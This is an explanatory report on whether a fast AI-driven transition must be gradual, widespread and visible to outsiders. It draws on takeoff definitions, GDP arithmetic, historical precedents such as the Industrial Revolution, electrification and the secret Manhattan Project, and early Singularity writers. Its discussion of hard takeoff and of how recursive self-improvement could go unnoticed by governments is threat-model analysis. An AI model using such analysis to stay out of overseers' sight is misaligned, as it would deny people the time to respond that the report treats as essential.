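# Must a Rapid Technological Transition Be Visible and Widespread?

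## What it means for a transition to be fast, widespread and visible

A technological transition is a change in technology large enough to alter how fast an economy grows or who makes its main decisions. The spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution were two such transitions. Some writers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to bring a third, and they have argued for decades over how it would arrive. One view is that so large a change must spread through firms, markets and daily life, which would give everyone years to see it coming. Another is that it could happen inside a single laboratory, in months or even days, with few outward signs until it was over.

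The question combines three claims: that a transition must take years, that it must involve many people, and that people must notice it. Each claim could be true while the others are false, although people will probably accept all three if they are thinking of the railways and reject all three if they are imagining a secret laboratory.

### Three claims that can come apart

A large change can escape notice if it is slow enough. A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* cites estimates, which he admits are "kind of made-up", that the world economy grew about fiftyfold between 5000 BC and AD 1000. That is roughly 0.07 percent a year. Over a farmer's thirty harvests, the economy would have grown by about 2 percent, and one bad summer would have hidden the difference.

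A change can be fast and still be visible. The chatbot ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Language models drafted the text of this report from the research organisation RAND, and human researchers checked it. ChatGPT's arrival was hardly a transition in itself, but it was quick, reached many people and received heavy press coverage.

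Wide use does not guarantee that people understand what they are using. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source programmers. As Sarma and colleagues recount, the programmers worked 19 percent more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The tools have improved since. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI tools made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, find this figure hard to interpret but think the upward trend is clear. One reason for caution is that the survey relies on self-reports, and the programmers in the trial were wrong even about the direction of the effect.

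A project can also be visible without being fast or widespread. A state laboratory could spend fifteen years building a machine while reporters covered its work, without any household or rival firm necessarily adopting the result.

### Takeoff, diffusion, locality and observability

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The research group AI Impacts describes it more loosely, as AI going from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. A soft takeoff lasts years and a hard takeoff lasts days to months, although the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge defined the terms differently. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom instead called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. A five-year takeoff is therefore soft on the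 first scale and moderate on Bostrom's.

The length of a takeoff also depends on which start and end points one chooses. The usual starting point is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma and colleagues define as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The usual end point is superintelligence. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra calls both terms slippery. She prefers to ask how many years of progress in batteries, materials or robotics, at the old human pace, the world would make in one calendar year.

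How fast a transition looks can depend heavily on which tasks are used to measure it. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives about a 50 percent chance that AI will take under three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to being able to do all of them. For the same progression in AI research tasks, the chance falls to about 30 percent. The figures differ because Davidson expects AI to take over AI research before the wider economy, so that progress has already sped up by the time AI can do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks.

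"Gradual" is also ambiguous, because it can describe a change that takes a long time or a change without jumps. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the difference with the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous, since no point on it is much higher than the points a millimetre away, but still very steep. Likewise, a takeoff might pass through every intermediate level of ability and be over in three years. The claim that a transition must be gradual matters to outsiders mainly if it means that the transition takes a long time, since the absence of jumps does not by itself give them any time.

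Diffusion is the spread of an existing technology through firms, households and governments. Sarma and colleagues separate three dates that forecasters often confuse: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when people use it in ordinary products and work; and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. Electricity raised productivity across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories first adopted it. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

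AI capabilities can advance faster than people adopt them because a laboratory can improve a system largely on its own, while adoption depends on decisions by everyone else. A hospital or a bank has to settle who is liable for mistakes, get approval from regulators and reorganise its work around the new tool. Automating physical work also requires robots and factories. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no impact from AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

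AI could also speed up the research that produces it. Better algorithms get more capable AI out of the same chips, and that AI can then help find even better algorithms. Progress would keep accelerating only if each round of help outweighed the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement.

A gap between capability and use can also arise from the kind of ability that improves. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow kind has to feed back into research for the loop to run, so in their model progress in algorithms can accelerate while economic growth does not. They call this division a strong simplification. An AI that was very good at improving algorithms would probably also be good at mathematics and at writing software generally, and people outside the laboratory would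 see some of that.

The gap may be shorter for AI than it was for electricity. Companies can distribute software over the internet almost at once, and Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment by working out how each firm could use it. People who expect slow diffusion answer that how quickly people sign up for a chatbot is a poor guide to how long it takes to rebuild a business around one.

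Locality is the degree to which a transition happens inside one project instead of across many. It is distinct from diffusion, which is how widely the technology is used. One company could train a model that half the world's offices rent, or a dozen laboratories could advance together while hardly anyone else uses what they have made.

A transition is observable if people outside the projects concerned could tell from available evidence that it is under way. It can be observable even if nobody reads that evidence or everybody misreads it. An argument that such evidence must exist therefore does not establish the stronger claim that people must notice the transition.

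People can see that progress is fast without knowing what is causing it. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) models AI research as a loop and compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the ratio of the two passes 1, small improvements start to compound from one generation of systems to the next. Just past that point they compound very slowly, so an observer could not easily distinguish this from ordinary acceleration. Rapid progress can also come from more money, chips and researchers while the ratio is still below 1. The model is deliberately minimal and does not estimate where real laboratories stand, but it shows that someone tracking the pace of progress could miss the start of compounding, or infer it where it has not happened.

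### Growth rates and doubling times

Many arguments about transitions use the size of the economy as their measure. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a period, usually a year. Counting only final goods and services avoids double counting, such as including the flour a bakery buys and then the bread made from it. World output is the sum of all countries' GDP, and real growth is the growth in output after removing the effect of rising prices.

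Growth rates of 0.1 percent and 100 percent are hard to picture on one scale, so writers on the subject often use the doubling time instead: how long a quantity takes to double at its current rate of growth. Converting between them takes one step. If output grows by a fraction g each year, it is multiplied by 1 + g every year, and after T years by (1 + g)^T. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for g gives

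g = 2^(1/T) − 1,

with T in years. For a doubling time of four years, 2^(1/4) is about 1.19, so growth is about 19 percent a year. For one year it is 100 percent.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Size of the economy after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.07% | 2% larger |
| 500 years | 0.14% | 4% larger |
| 35 years | 2% | 1.8 times as large |
| 4 years | 19% | about 180 times as large |
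| 1 year | 100% | about a billion times as large |

The last column is only arithmetic, since physical limits would stop annual doubling long before the thirtieth doubling. The 2 percent row matches the growth rate Cotra gives in Planned Obsolescence for economies at the technological frontier. The difference between the bottom two rows matters for a test by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling.

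GDP is convenient because governments already publish it, but it can be a late signal. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else, and describes a world in which AI technology improves slowly but has no major effect on output until it is nearly able to transform the economy. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the AI part begins at 0.1 percent of output and doubles every year, while the rest stands still. In the fifth year the whole economy grows by less than 2 percent, which would alarm nobody. In the tenth it grows by about 34 percent. The AI part doubles in both years, so anyone tracking it separately would have had plenty of warning.

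GDP also leaves out value that people receive without paying for it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the benefit consumers get from chatbots, beyond what they pay, substantially exceeds the revenue of the firms selling them. So a small contribution to measured output is weak evidence that little has changed.

### Time to respond

The dispute matters in practice because people outside the laboratories can react only to what they know about. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, wrote that AI models would soon be able to improve themselves without human intervention, and that he was concerned no one was prepared for the consequences. He also expected laboratories to slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026).

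According to *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, Bostrom prefers a slow takeoff because it would give humanity time to coordinate and to work out how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. In *Planned Obsolescence*, Cotra similarly argues for slowing AI down if that would give people a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before they had to deal with that of 2200. Both arguments depend on people learning of the transition early enough to use the extra time, since outsiders who learn of a five-year takeoff in its last month have only a month to respond.

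Whether a government sees a fast transition also depends on how often it measures. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities emerged in the late 2020s. A government that relied on yearly statistics could miss a six-month takeoff entirely. They would also divide the monitoring among different officials. Labour and education ministries can track economic effects, which leave more time to observe and adjust. Security agencies have to track capability itself, because a dangerous system can do harm while very few people are using it.

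## How visible earlier transitions were to the people living through them

The British state published no estimates of national output in the eighteenth century, so nobody could look up the growth rate. Historians pieced together the figures in use today about two centuries later, from patchy records of trade, taxes and individual industries. People at the time judged the economy by the machines, prices, new towns and harvests they could see.

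### The Industrial Revolution

Historians usually date the Industrial Revolution in Britain from 1760 to 1830. The economist Robin Hanson counts it as the latest of humanity's growth modes, each of which doubled economic output much faster than the one before. In 1769, James Watt patented a steam engine that wasted far less coal, and Richard Arkwright patented a machine for spinning cotton. Joel Mokyr's *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution* reports that cotton output grew by 1.37 percent a year between 1700 and 1760 and by 7.57 percent a year between 1760 and 1800. Growth in linen, an older trade, rose only slightly, from 1.25 to 1.44 percent a year.

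Historians have changed their minds about whether the economy as a whole sped up too. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, in a pioneering study of 1962, found a marked acceleration after about 1785. Two decades later Nick Crafts and Knick Harley reworked the estimates and gave more weight to the many industries that had changed little. Harley, in *British Industrialization Before 1841*, put industrial growth about a third below the earlier figures. Mokyr sets the rival estimates side by side, in percent per year:

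| Period | Income per head, Deane and Cole | Income per head, Crafts | Industrial output, Deane and Cole | Industrial output, Crafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 1760–1800 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 1.24 | 1.96 |
| 1800–1830 | 1.61 | 0.52 | 4.4 | 3.0 |

Crafts estimates that income per head rose by about 7 percent between 1760 and 1800, too little for most workers to notice over a forty-year working life.

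The revision also raised the estimate of how rich Britain was in 1760. Estimates of output in the mid-nineteenth century hardly changed, so slower growth up to then implies a higher starting point. In *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* (2003), the historian E. A. Wrigley calculates that output per head rose by 29 percent between 1760 and 1831 on Crafts's figures, against 87 percent on Deane and Cole's.

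These numbers are sensitive to the prices assumed. Javier Cuenca argued in 1994 that cotton prices had fallen faster than Crafts and Harley assumed, so output must have grown faster. His correction raises growth in total output between 1760 and 1801 from about 1 percent a year to about 1.4 percent. Population grew by some 40 percent over the same years, so income per head rose by about 6 percent at the lower rate and about 25 percent at the higher one.

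Mokyr thinks nobody should have expected a sharp break in total output. He imagines a modern sector that starts with 10 percent of output and grows by 4 percent a year, while everything else grows by 1 percent. Total growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by each sector's share of output, so it starts at 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 percent. Ten years later it has risen only to 1.39 percent. The modern sector takes 74 years to reach half of output, when the economy grows by 2.5 percent a year. These hypothetical numbers fit the British record fairly well.

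His conclusion that abrupt change in a whole economy is mathematically impossible is too strong. The result depends on the 4 percent, since a small sector that doubled every year would soon raise growth in the whole economy. British growth stayed gradual because the fastest-growing industries were small and even they grew at a moderate pace compared with doubling every year.

### Did Adam Smith notice?

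Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, seven years after Watt's patent. Watt had worked at Glasgow University from 1756 to 1765, and Smith was a professor there for most of that time. At the book's bicentenary in Glasgow, the economist Charles Kindleberger suggested that Smith had been "totally unaware" of the technological changes around him. The historians Asa Briggs and Max Hartwell protested strongly, as Kindleberger recalled in *Was Adam Smith a Monetarist or a Keynesian?* (1984). Kennedy agrees with Kindleberger in *What Industrial Revolution?* (2005) and doubts that Smith's contemporaries noticed the changes either.

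Smith saw that technology was improving. He claimed that the real price of watches might have fallen by 95 percent in a century, as Conversable Economist's *Adam Smith's Watch-Making Example* (2016) recounts. The economists Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda later checked this claim against the value of stolen watches in London court records and found a fall of about 75 percent per century, before allowing for better quality. Smith was roughly right about watches, but a person could notice that they were getting cheaper without foreseeing factories.

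Wrigley is cited on both sides. Big Sky Ideas' *Classical economists did not notice the leap while it was happening* (2012) quotes him describing the classical economists as "not merely unconscious" of the changes but committed to a theory of development that had no room for them. Mokyr, however, cites him to show that these economists knew the new machinery perfectly well. Both can be true if they saw the machines but expected growth to stop anyway.

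Adam Smith and David Ricardo had good reasons to expect economic growth to end. Smith thought that soil, climate and position gave each country a "full complement of riches", beyond which it could not advance. The Dutch government could borrow at 2 percent when the English government paid 3, and Smith took this as a sign that Holland was running out of profitable investments, as England eventually would. Ricardo argued that as population grows, farmers have to work poorer land, and each extra worker adds less food. The argument was sound for an economy that took its fuel, fodder and raw materials from the land. Coal loosened the limit because it let industry use energy that plants had stored over millions of years.

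Wrigley argues that the Industrial Revolution was distinguished less by faster growth than by the absence of the slowdown that had ended Dutch expansion. People in 1800 could not have known that this slowdown would not come. Ricardo still expected rising rents to absorb any gain in productivity. According to North, in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, rents instead fell by half as a share of national income in the decades after Ricardo wrote.

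The changes astonished other contemporaries. Patrick Colquhoun, a Scottish merchant and statistician, wrote in 1814 that the rapid progress of British manufactures over thirty years "exceeds all credibility". A year later the mill owner Robert Owen wrote that manufacturing was giving the country's inhabitants a new character. What people saw also depended on where they lived. The new industries were in a few districts, and Jane Austen, whose novels scarcely mention them, lived mostly in the south.

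Mokyr uses such evidence to reject the idea that people were unaware, but he concedes that nobody in 1815 could tell whether the burst of progress would last. Kindleberger's critics have the better case on whether people noticed new technology, but the evidence favours Kindleberger on whether anyone foresaw sustained growth.

### Electricity in the factory

Electric power arrived with much publicity. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan produced working light bulbs around 1879, and the first power stations opened soon after. At the Paris exposition of 1900, visitors could walk through a hall of dynamos, the machines that turn motion into electric current. The American historian Henry Adams wrote that he began to feel the dynamos as a moral force, much as early Christians felt the Cross.

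Around 1900, only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, published in Faster, Please!, takes both figures from the economist Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990).

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, continue the account into the 1920s. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929. They measure its effect by total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used. In American manufacturing, this had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

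The delay came largely from the buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Owners who bought electric motors at first used each one to drive a whole group of machines through the same kind of shafts. The larger gains came when every machine had its own motor. Builders no longer needed walls strong enough to support the shafts, so they could put up light, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Managers could also alter one department without stopping the rest. But these changes usually required a new factory, and it did not pay to scrap an old one that still worked.

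David and Wright credit economic conditions as well as electricity. Power from central stations became much cheaper after about 1914. The end of mass immigration from Europe helped raise the price of industrial labour, relative to other prices, to 50 to 70 percent above its level a decade earlier, which encouraged firms to reorganise. The investment boom of the 1920s then paid for the new plants.

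People at the time could have studied the use of individual electric motors in factories before its effects appeared in national figures. Ford's Highland Park plant was running some of its machines this way just before the First World War, and the company publicized its production system. But an economist who looked only at manufacturing productivity in 1915 could reasonably have called electrification a disappointment. David and Wright add that later economists and historians often overlooked the productivity surge that followed.

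### The atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938 and published the result within weeks. Less than seven years later, American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Manhattan Project, which built them, took about three years from the army's entry in 1942. It cost roughly $2 billion at the time, which *Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, AI Impacts, 2020) puts at about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Its workforce peaked at around 125,000 in 1944, and most of them did not know what they were making.

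Grace notes that over about a thousand years before nuclear weapons, explosives went from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

The Manhattan Project was too large to be invisible, but its purpose could be kept secret. American physicists had agreed among themselves in 1940 to withhold papers on fission, and wartime censorship covered the press. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in military spending, came across the project's factories in 1943. The Secretary of War asked him not to investigate them, and he complied. Truman received a full account only in April 1945, after becoming president.

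Some outsiders worked out part of the truth. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov searched foreign journals and found that the leading American researchers had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge him to build a Soviet bomb. In 1944 an American magazine printed a story by Cleve Cartmill about a uranium bomb. Its description of the bomb was accurate enough that investigators visited the editor, although he and Cartmill had relied on published physics.

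Flerov's expertise let him infer from the silence that a project probably existed, but he had no way to tell how far it had got. Moscow already had better information, since its spies in Britain had sent reports on bomb research the previous autumn. The German physicists, who knew the science as well as anyone, drew no such conclusion. Ten of them were in British custody when the news of Hiroshima came, and hidden microphones recorded Werner Heisenberg's initial disbelief.

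The atomic bomb is a limited precedent for an economic transition. It changed war and diplomacy immediately but had little effect on economic growth, and its developers did not need to find customers. Its development also depended on wartime powers over the press, the budget and the workforce.

### Computers and the productivity J-curve

Computers were in plain view by the 1980s. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour had grown by nearly 3 percent a year in the quarter-century after the Second World War, but it grew by only about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995. Growth then returned to nearly 3 percent for about a decade before slowing again.

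David answered in 1990 that people were looking too early. The microprocessor was then about twenty years old, roughly the age of the light bulb in 1900. A few years later, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel gave the simpler explanation that computers made up only about 2 percent of the country's capital stock, too little to lift the total much. Mokyr's weighted average leads to the same conclusion about cotton.

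Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed a further reason in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). To benefit from a general-purpose technology, firms have to retrain staff, redesign their work and develop new products. These investments cost money now and pay off later, but national accounts leave most of them out. Statisticians therefore count the workers who do the redesigning but not what those workers produce.

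Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit of goods a year. For two years the firm moves ten of them from production to rebuilding its work around computers. They create an asset worth 20 units, which is useful only once complete. In the third year the ten return to production, and the 100 workers make 110 units. Of the 10 extra units, 5 are an ordinary return on the asset, at 25 percent of its value a year, and 5 are a true gain in productivity.

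| Year | Goods produced | Uncounted investment | Measured productivity | Productivity with the asset counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 110 | 0 | 110 | about 105 |

In the official figures, productivity falls by 10 percent, stays low for two years and then rises by 22 percent, which makes a rough J when plotted over time. Actual productivity never fell, and it rose by about 5 percent. The official figures exaggerate the later rise because statisticians do not count the redesign as an input either.

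Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated the hidden investment from the stock market value of firms with more software, hardware and research. They put American productivity at the end of 2017 about 16 percent above the official level, with software accounting for much of the gap. Share prices also reflect market power and optimism, so the size of the correction is uncertain. Forecasters face a harder problem, because the dip in productivity looks the same whether a firm is building something valuable or wasting its money, so flat productivity at firms adopting AI could mean either.

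### How often technology has jumped

The four cases are famous, and writers on AI tend to choose whichever suits their argument. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) is a more systematic attempt to find out how often technology leaps ahead of its past trend.

The researchers measured a jump by how many years early it came. They divided the progress since the last data point by the old yearly rate, then subtracted the years that had passed. If a measure had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago and now stands at 800, it has made 200 / 2 = 100 years of progress in 5 years, which is a jump of 95 years. They called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything longer large. They called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure from it unmistakable.

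Of the 38 trends examined, 20 had a jump of more than ten years' worth of progress, and 15 had a large one. Twelve trends, or 32 percent, had a jump that was both large and robust. Ten events accounted for all of the large, robust jumps, including the first Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the atomic bomb. The bomb's energy per unit of weight was about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend.

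These shares overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers looked for trends likely to contain them. AI Impacts treats the results as a loose upper bound for similar technologies, though some of the short or poorly recorded trends could contain undetected jumps.

Whether a technology appears to have jumped depends heavily on the measure. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in power per unit of weight, but the researchers found no clear jump in the destruction that a given sum of money could buy. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years early on a steeper curve that fits the earlier data better. Single features of products, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, jumped an average of 4.6 times per trend, compared with 0.7 for other measures. An engineer can greatly improve one feature by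 sacrificing others, as the German army did with the Paris Gun, which fired shells to a record height but was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city.

Large effects on society did not require a jump either. Penicillin caused no abrupt change in the trend of American syphilis deaths. The printing press mattered more for the faster growth that followed it, as the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43. Grace found that growth changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden advance is a reason to expect further fast progress.

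### Speed and visibility

The evidence that transitions are gradual is fairly consistent for whole economies but much weaker for individual technologies. Cotton machinery, electric motors and computers all took decades to raise national productivity noticeably, for well-understood reasons: new industries start small, old factories stay in use, and firms take time to reorganise. A future technology would be slow for these reasons only if it faced the same obstacles. The atomic bomb faced none of them, because its builders needed only a few working devices and had a single customer paying for the work.

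A fast change could be more visible than a slow one. When the first transatlantic telegraph cable began working in 1858, the time needed to send a short message across the ocean fell from more than a week by ship to hours, and New York held a parade on Broadway. British economic growth had risen slowly for decades without any comparable moment. A fast change could even be predictable. Grace points out that anyone tracking rockets in the 1950s could have foreseen the intercontinental missile, because a rocket has to reach a certain speed to fly that far, and rocket speeds were rising faster than those of aircraft.

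The Manhattan Project stayed hidden for three years because a government worked hard to hide it, and three years is long enough to count as a soft takeoff by the definition used here. In the other three cases, the technology was public and people wrote about it at length. But they could not observe how long the growth would last, and more frequent statistics would not have helped.

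## Smooth acceleration or sudden break: the first Singularity writers, 1958-2005

People in 1815 could see the new machines but could not tell whether the growth would last. The first writers to predict a transition driven by machine intelligence mostly assumed that growth would continue, but they disagreed about whether ordinary progress would keep speeding up or a sudden break would occur.

### From von Neumann to Solomonoff

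The word "singularity" entered the subject in Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann, a mathematician and pioneer of the electronic computer. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. He gave the idea one sentence and did not mention a date, a mechanism or intelligent machines. Von Neumann (1955) had already written in *Can We Survive Technology?* that even smaller changes than those then in prospect profoundly transform political and social relationships, a kind of change that everyone lives through.

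In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the British statistician Irving John Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educating it, teaching it its own construction and asking it to design a larger and more economical machine. He expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, meaning one far faster than any before. Medicine, for instance, would make giant strides every month. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

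Three years later, Good (1965) gave the argument its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

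Good said little about advance warning. He expected unemployment, but in his 1962 account people lose their jobs to robots that the intelligent machines have designed. If events came in that order, job losses would come too late to serve as a warning.

Ray Solomonoff, a physicist who worked on the theory of machine learning, turned the idea into equations. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let c stand for the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with the human community equal to 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1, and R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers. Then

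dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

By the first equation, spending adds artificial researchers, and adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. By the second, computing per dollar improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff chose A so that the human community alone would double computing per dollar every four years, which gives A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.17. Together the equations yield

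dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2.

The term is squared because researchers make computers cheaper, which in turn allows more researchers. For any positive R, c becomes infinite at a finite date, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point". In his example, R is 0.1, meaning that a year's spending at starting prices buys a tenth of the human community's capacity, and the infinity point comes after about 11 years. Cutting the spending to a tenth delays it only to about 21 years.

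According to the equation with R = 0.1, an outside observer would see the community take almost ten years to grow tenfold and only about one more year to grow tenfold again. Solomonoff did not believe growth would become infinite, since infinities in science usually mean that the equations no longer hold, but he thought a hundredfold increase very likely. He compared the effect to receiving relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and digital computers in a single year.

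His example budget was $10 million a year, which one company or government agency could afford. The model therefore does not require the wider economy to adopt AI, but it does depend on hardware continuing to get cheaper, which in practice takes an industry with factories and customers.

### Vinge's essay of 1993

Vinge (1993) brought these strands together in *Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA symposium. He defined the Singularity as the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and old models of the future have to be discarded. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. It might arrive through intelligent computers, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, or biology.

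Vinge expected the public to see signs that the Singularity was approaching. Automation would replace increasingly high-level jobs, and old predictions of technological unemployment would finally come true. Ideas would spread faster, and even radical ones would soon become commonplace. But critics of machine intelligence would still get good press until hardware became as powerful as the brain.

He was much less hopeful that anyone would foresee the event itself. He thought it would probably happen faster than any earlier technical revolution, and that its trigger might surprise even the researchers. He imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been "catatonic" and they had only been adjusting parameters. The world might then enter a new era within a month or two, or a day or two.

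These two expectations are compatible if the symptoms show that a transition is possible without revealing its date. Vinge noted that small things can trigger the largest avalanche, and a skier can know that a slope is dangerous without knowing when it will slide. The expectations conflict if the same line of machines has to meet both, because catatonic models could not have taken over skilled jobs. Either narrower programs do the automating, as mathematics and design software had begun to do by 1993, or the last models before the event are already capable and the researchers have more warning than Vinge's joke implies.

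The symptoms could also appear without a Singularity following. Vinge described a future in which engineers fail to automate hardware design, so computing power levels off in the early 2000s. People would have very powerful machines and might regard the period as a golden age, but no superhuman intelligence would emerge. People could still automate many skilled jobs. This world would differ from one approaching the Singularity because machines would not take over the design of better machines, which is work most people never see.

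Vinge thought a sudden, unexpected transition could also be widespread. If networked computers were embedded everywhere, he wrote, it might seem as if human artefacts as a whole had suddenly awakened. He thought the gradual route, in which computers amplify human intelligence, was easier and already under way, although most of the people developing it did not recognise it as a route to such a transition. A slow transition could therefore go unnoticed even by the people producing it.

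### Kurzweil's case for continuity

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the fullest case, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), that the Singularity would be the steep part of a very old curve of progress. He argued that each stage of evolution, biological or technological, produces better tools for creating the next, so progress speeds up. He also argued that people invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which raises the growth rate. In his account, any single method eventually reaches its limit, but a new one then replaces it.

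His best evidence came from computing. He plotted the computing speed that $1,000 could buy, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Integrated circuits were the fifth technology to continue the trend, after mechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors. Bostrom similarly reported in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that the doubling time for processor speed had fallen from two years to eighteen months, and perhaps to twelve.

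Kurzweil then extended the pattern to technology in general, whose rate of progress he thought was doubling every decade. Compounded over a century, that comes to about 15,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, though Kurzweil put it at 20,000. He called the result "a rupture in the fabric of human history", but wrote that mathematically there would be no discontinuity and growth rates would stay finite. The change would look abrupt to people with unaided minds, but those who merged with the technology could follow it.

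He also explained why the public notices exponential growth late. In the 1980s the Internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years. This growth was not secret, but hardly anyone outside the field knew about it because few people had a reason to count the nodes. A decade later the Internet grew from 20 million to 80 million nodes, again in two years, and the effects were conspicuous.

The main criticism of Kurzweil's curves is that growth in one technology usually slows down. According to doc.surf's *Technological singularity*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook, observe that improvement tends to follow an S-shaped curve, accelerating and then levelling off. Kurzweil answers that a new S-curve starts when the old one flattens. His computing data show this happening several times, which is a fair reason to expect it again, but they cannot show that it must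 happen. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) nevertheless describes him as presenting the law as proof that the Singularity is inevitable. Solomonoff, who relied on the same succession of technologies, admitted that confidence in the undiscovered ones was "a faith based on performance of the past".

Kurzweil's wider claim about all technology is weaker, because progress has no unit of measurement. He conceded in Edge's *The Intelligent Universe* that the rate of large technological shifts is harder to measure than computing speed, though he thought the trends held despite disputes over the details. The choice of milestones matters a great deal. People remember recent inventions in more detail than ancient ones, so a list of turning points can appear to accelerate even if the underlying change was steady.

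The computing curve can also be checked against later hardware. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the mathematical appendix to Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, gives a fitted formula that predicts $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain, around 2023. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip that year, performed about 10^15 operations per second and sold for $25,000 or more. That is less than a hundredth of the predicted computing power per dollar. Hardware had kept improving, but the formula required the improvement to keep speeding up.

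The effect on living standards also fell short of the more hopeful expectations. A 2005 Econlib post about Kurzweil suggested that if output per person in 2025 was more than five times its 2005 level, growth would have made worries about debt and pensions trivial. A fivefold increase would have required growth of about 8.4 percent a year for twenty years. American output per person rose by roughly 30 percent in total.

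### Soft and hard takeoff

At a conference in September 2005, Vinge (2005) called the two pictures soft and hard takeoff. He defined a soft takeoff as one in which the complete transition takes years, and people may disagree about exactly when it began and ended. In a hard takeoff, the transition takes perhaps less than 100 hours and comes "without obvious precursors". He placed Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec on the soft side. His example of a hard takeoff was Greg Bear's story "Blood Music", and he considered a hard takeoff plausible or even likely.

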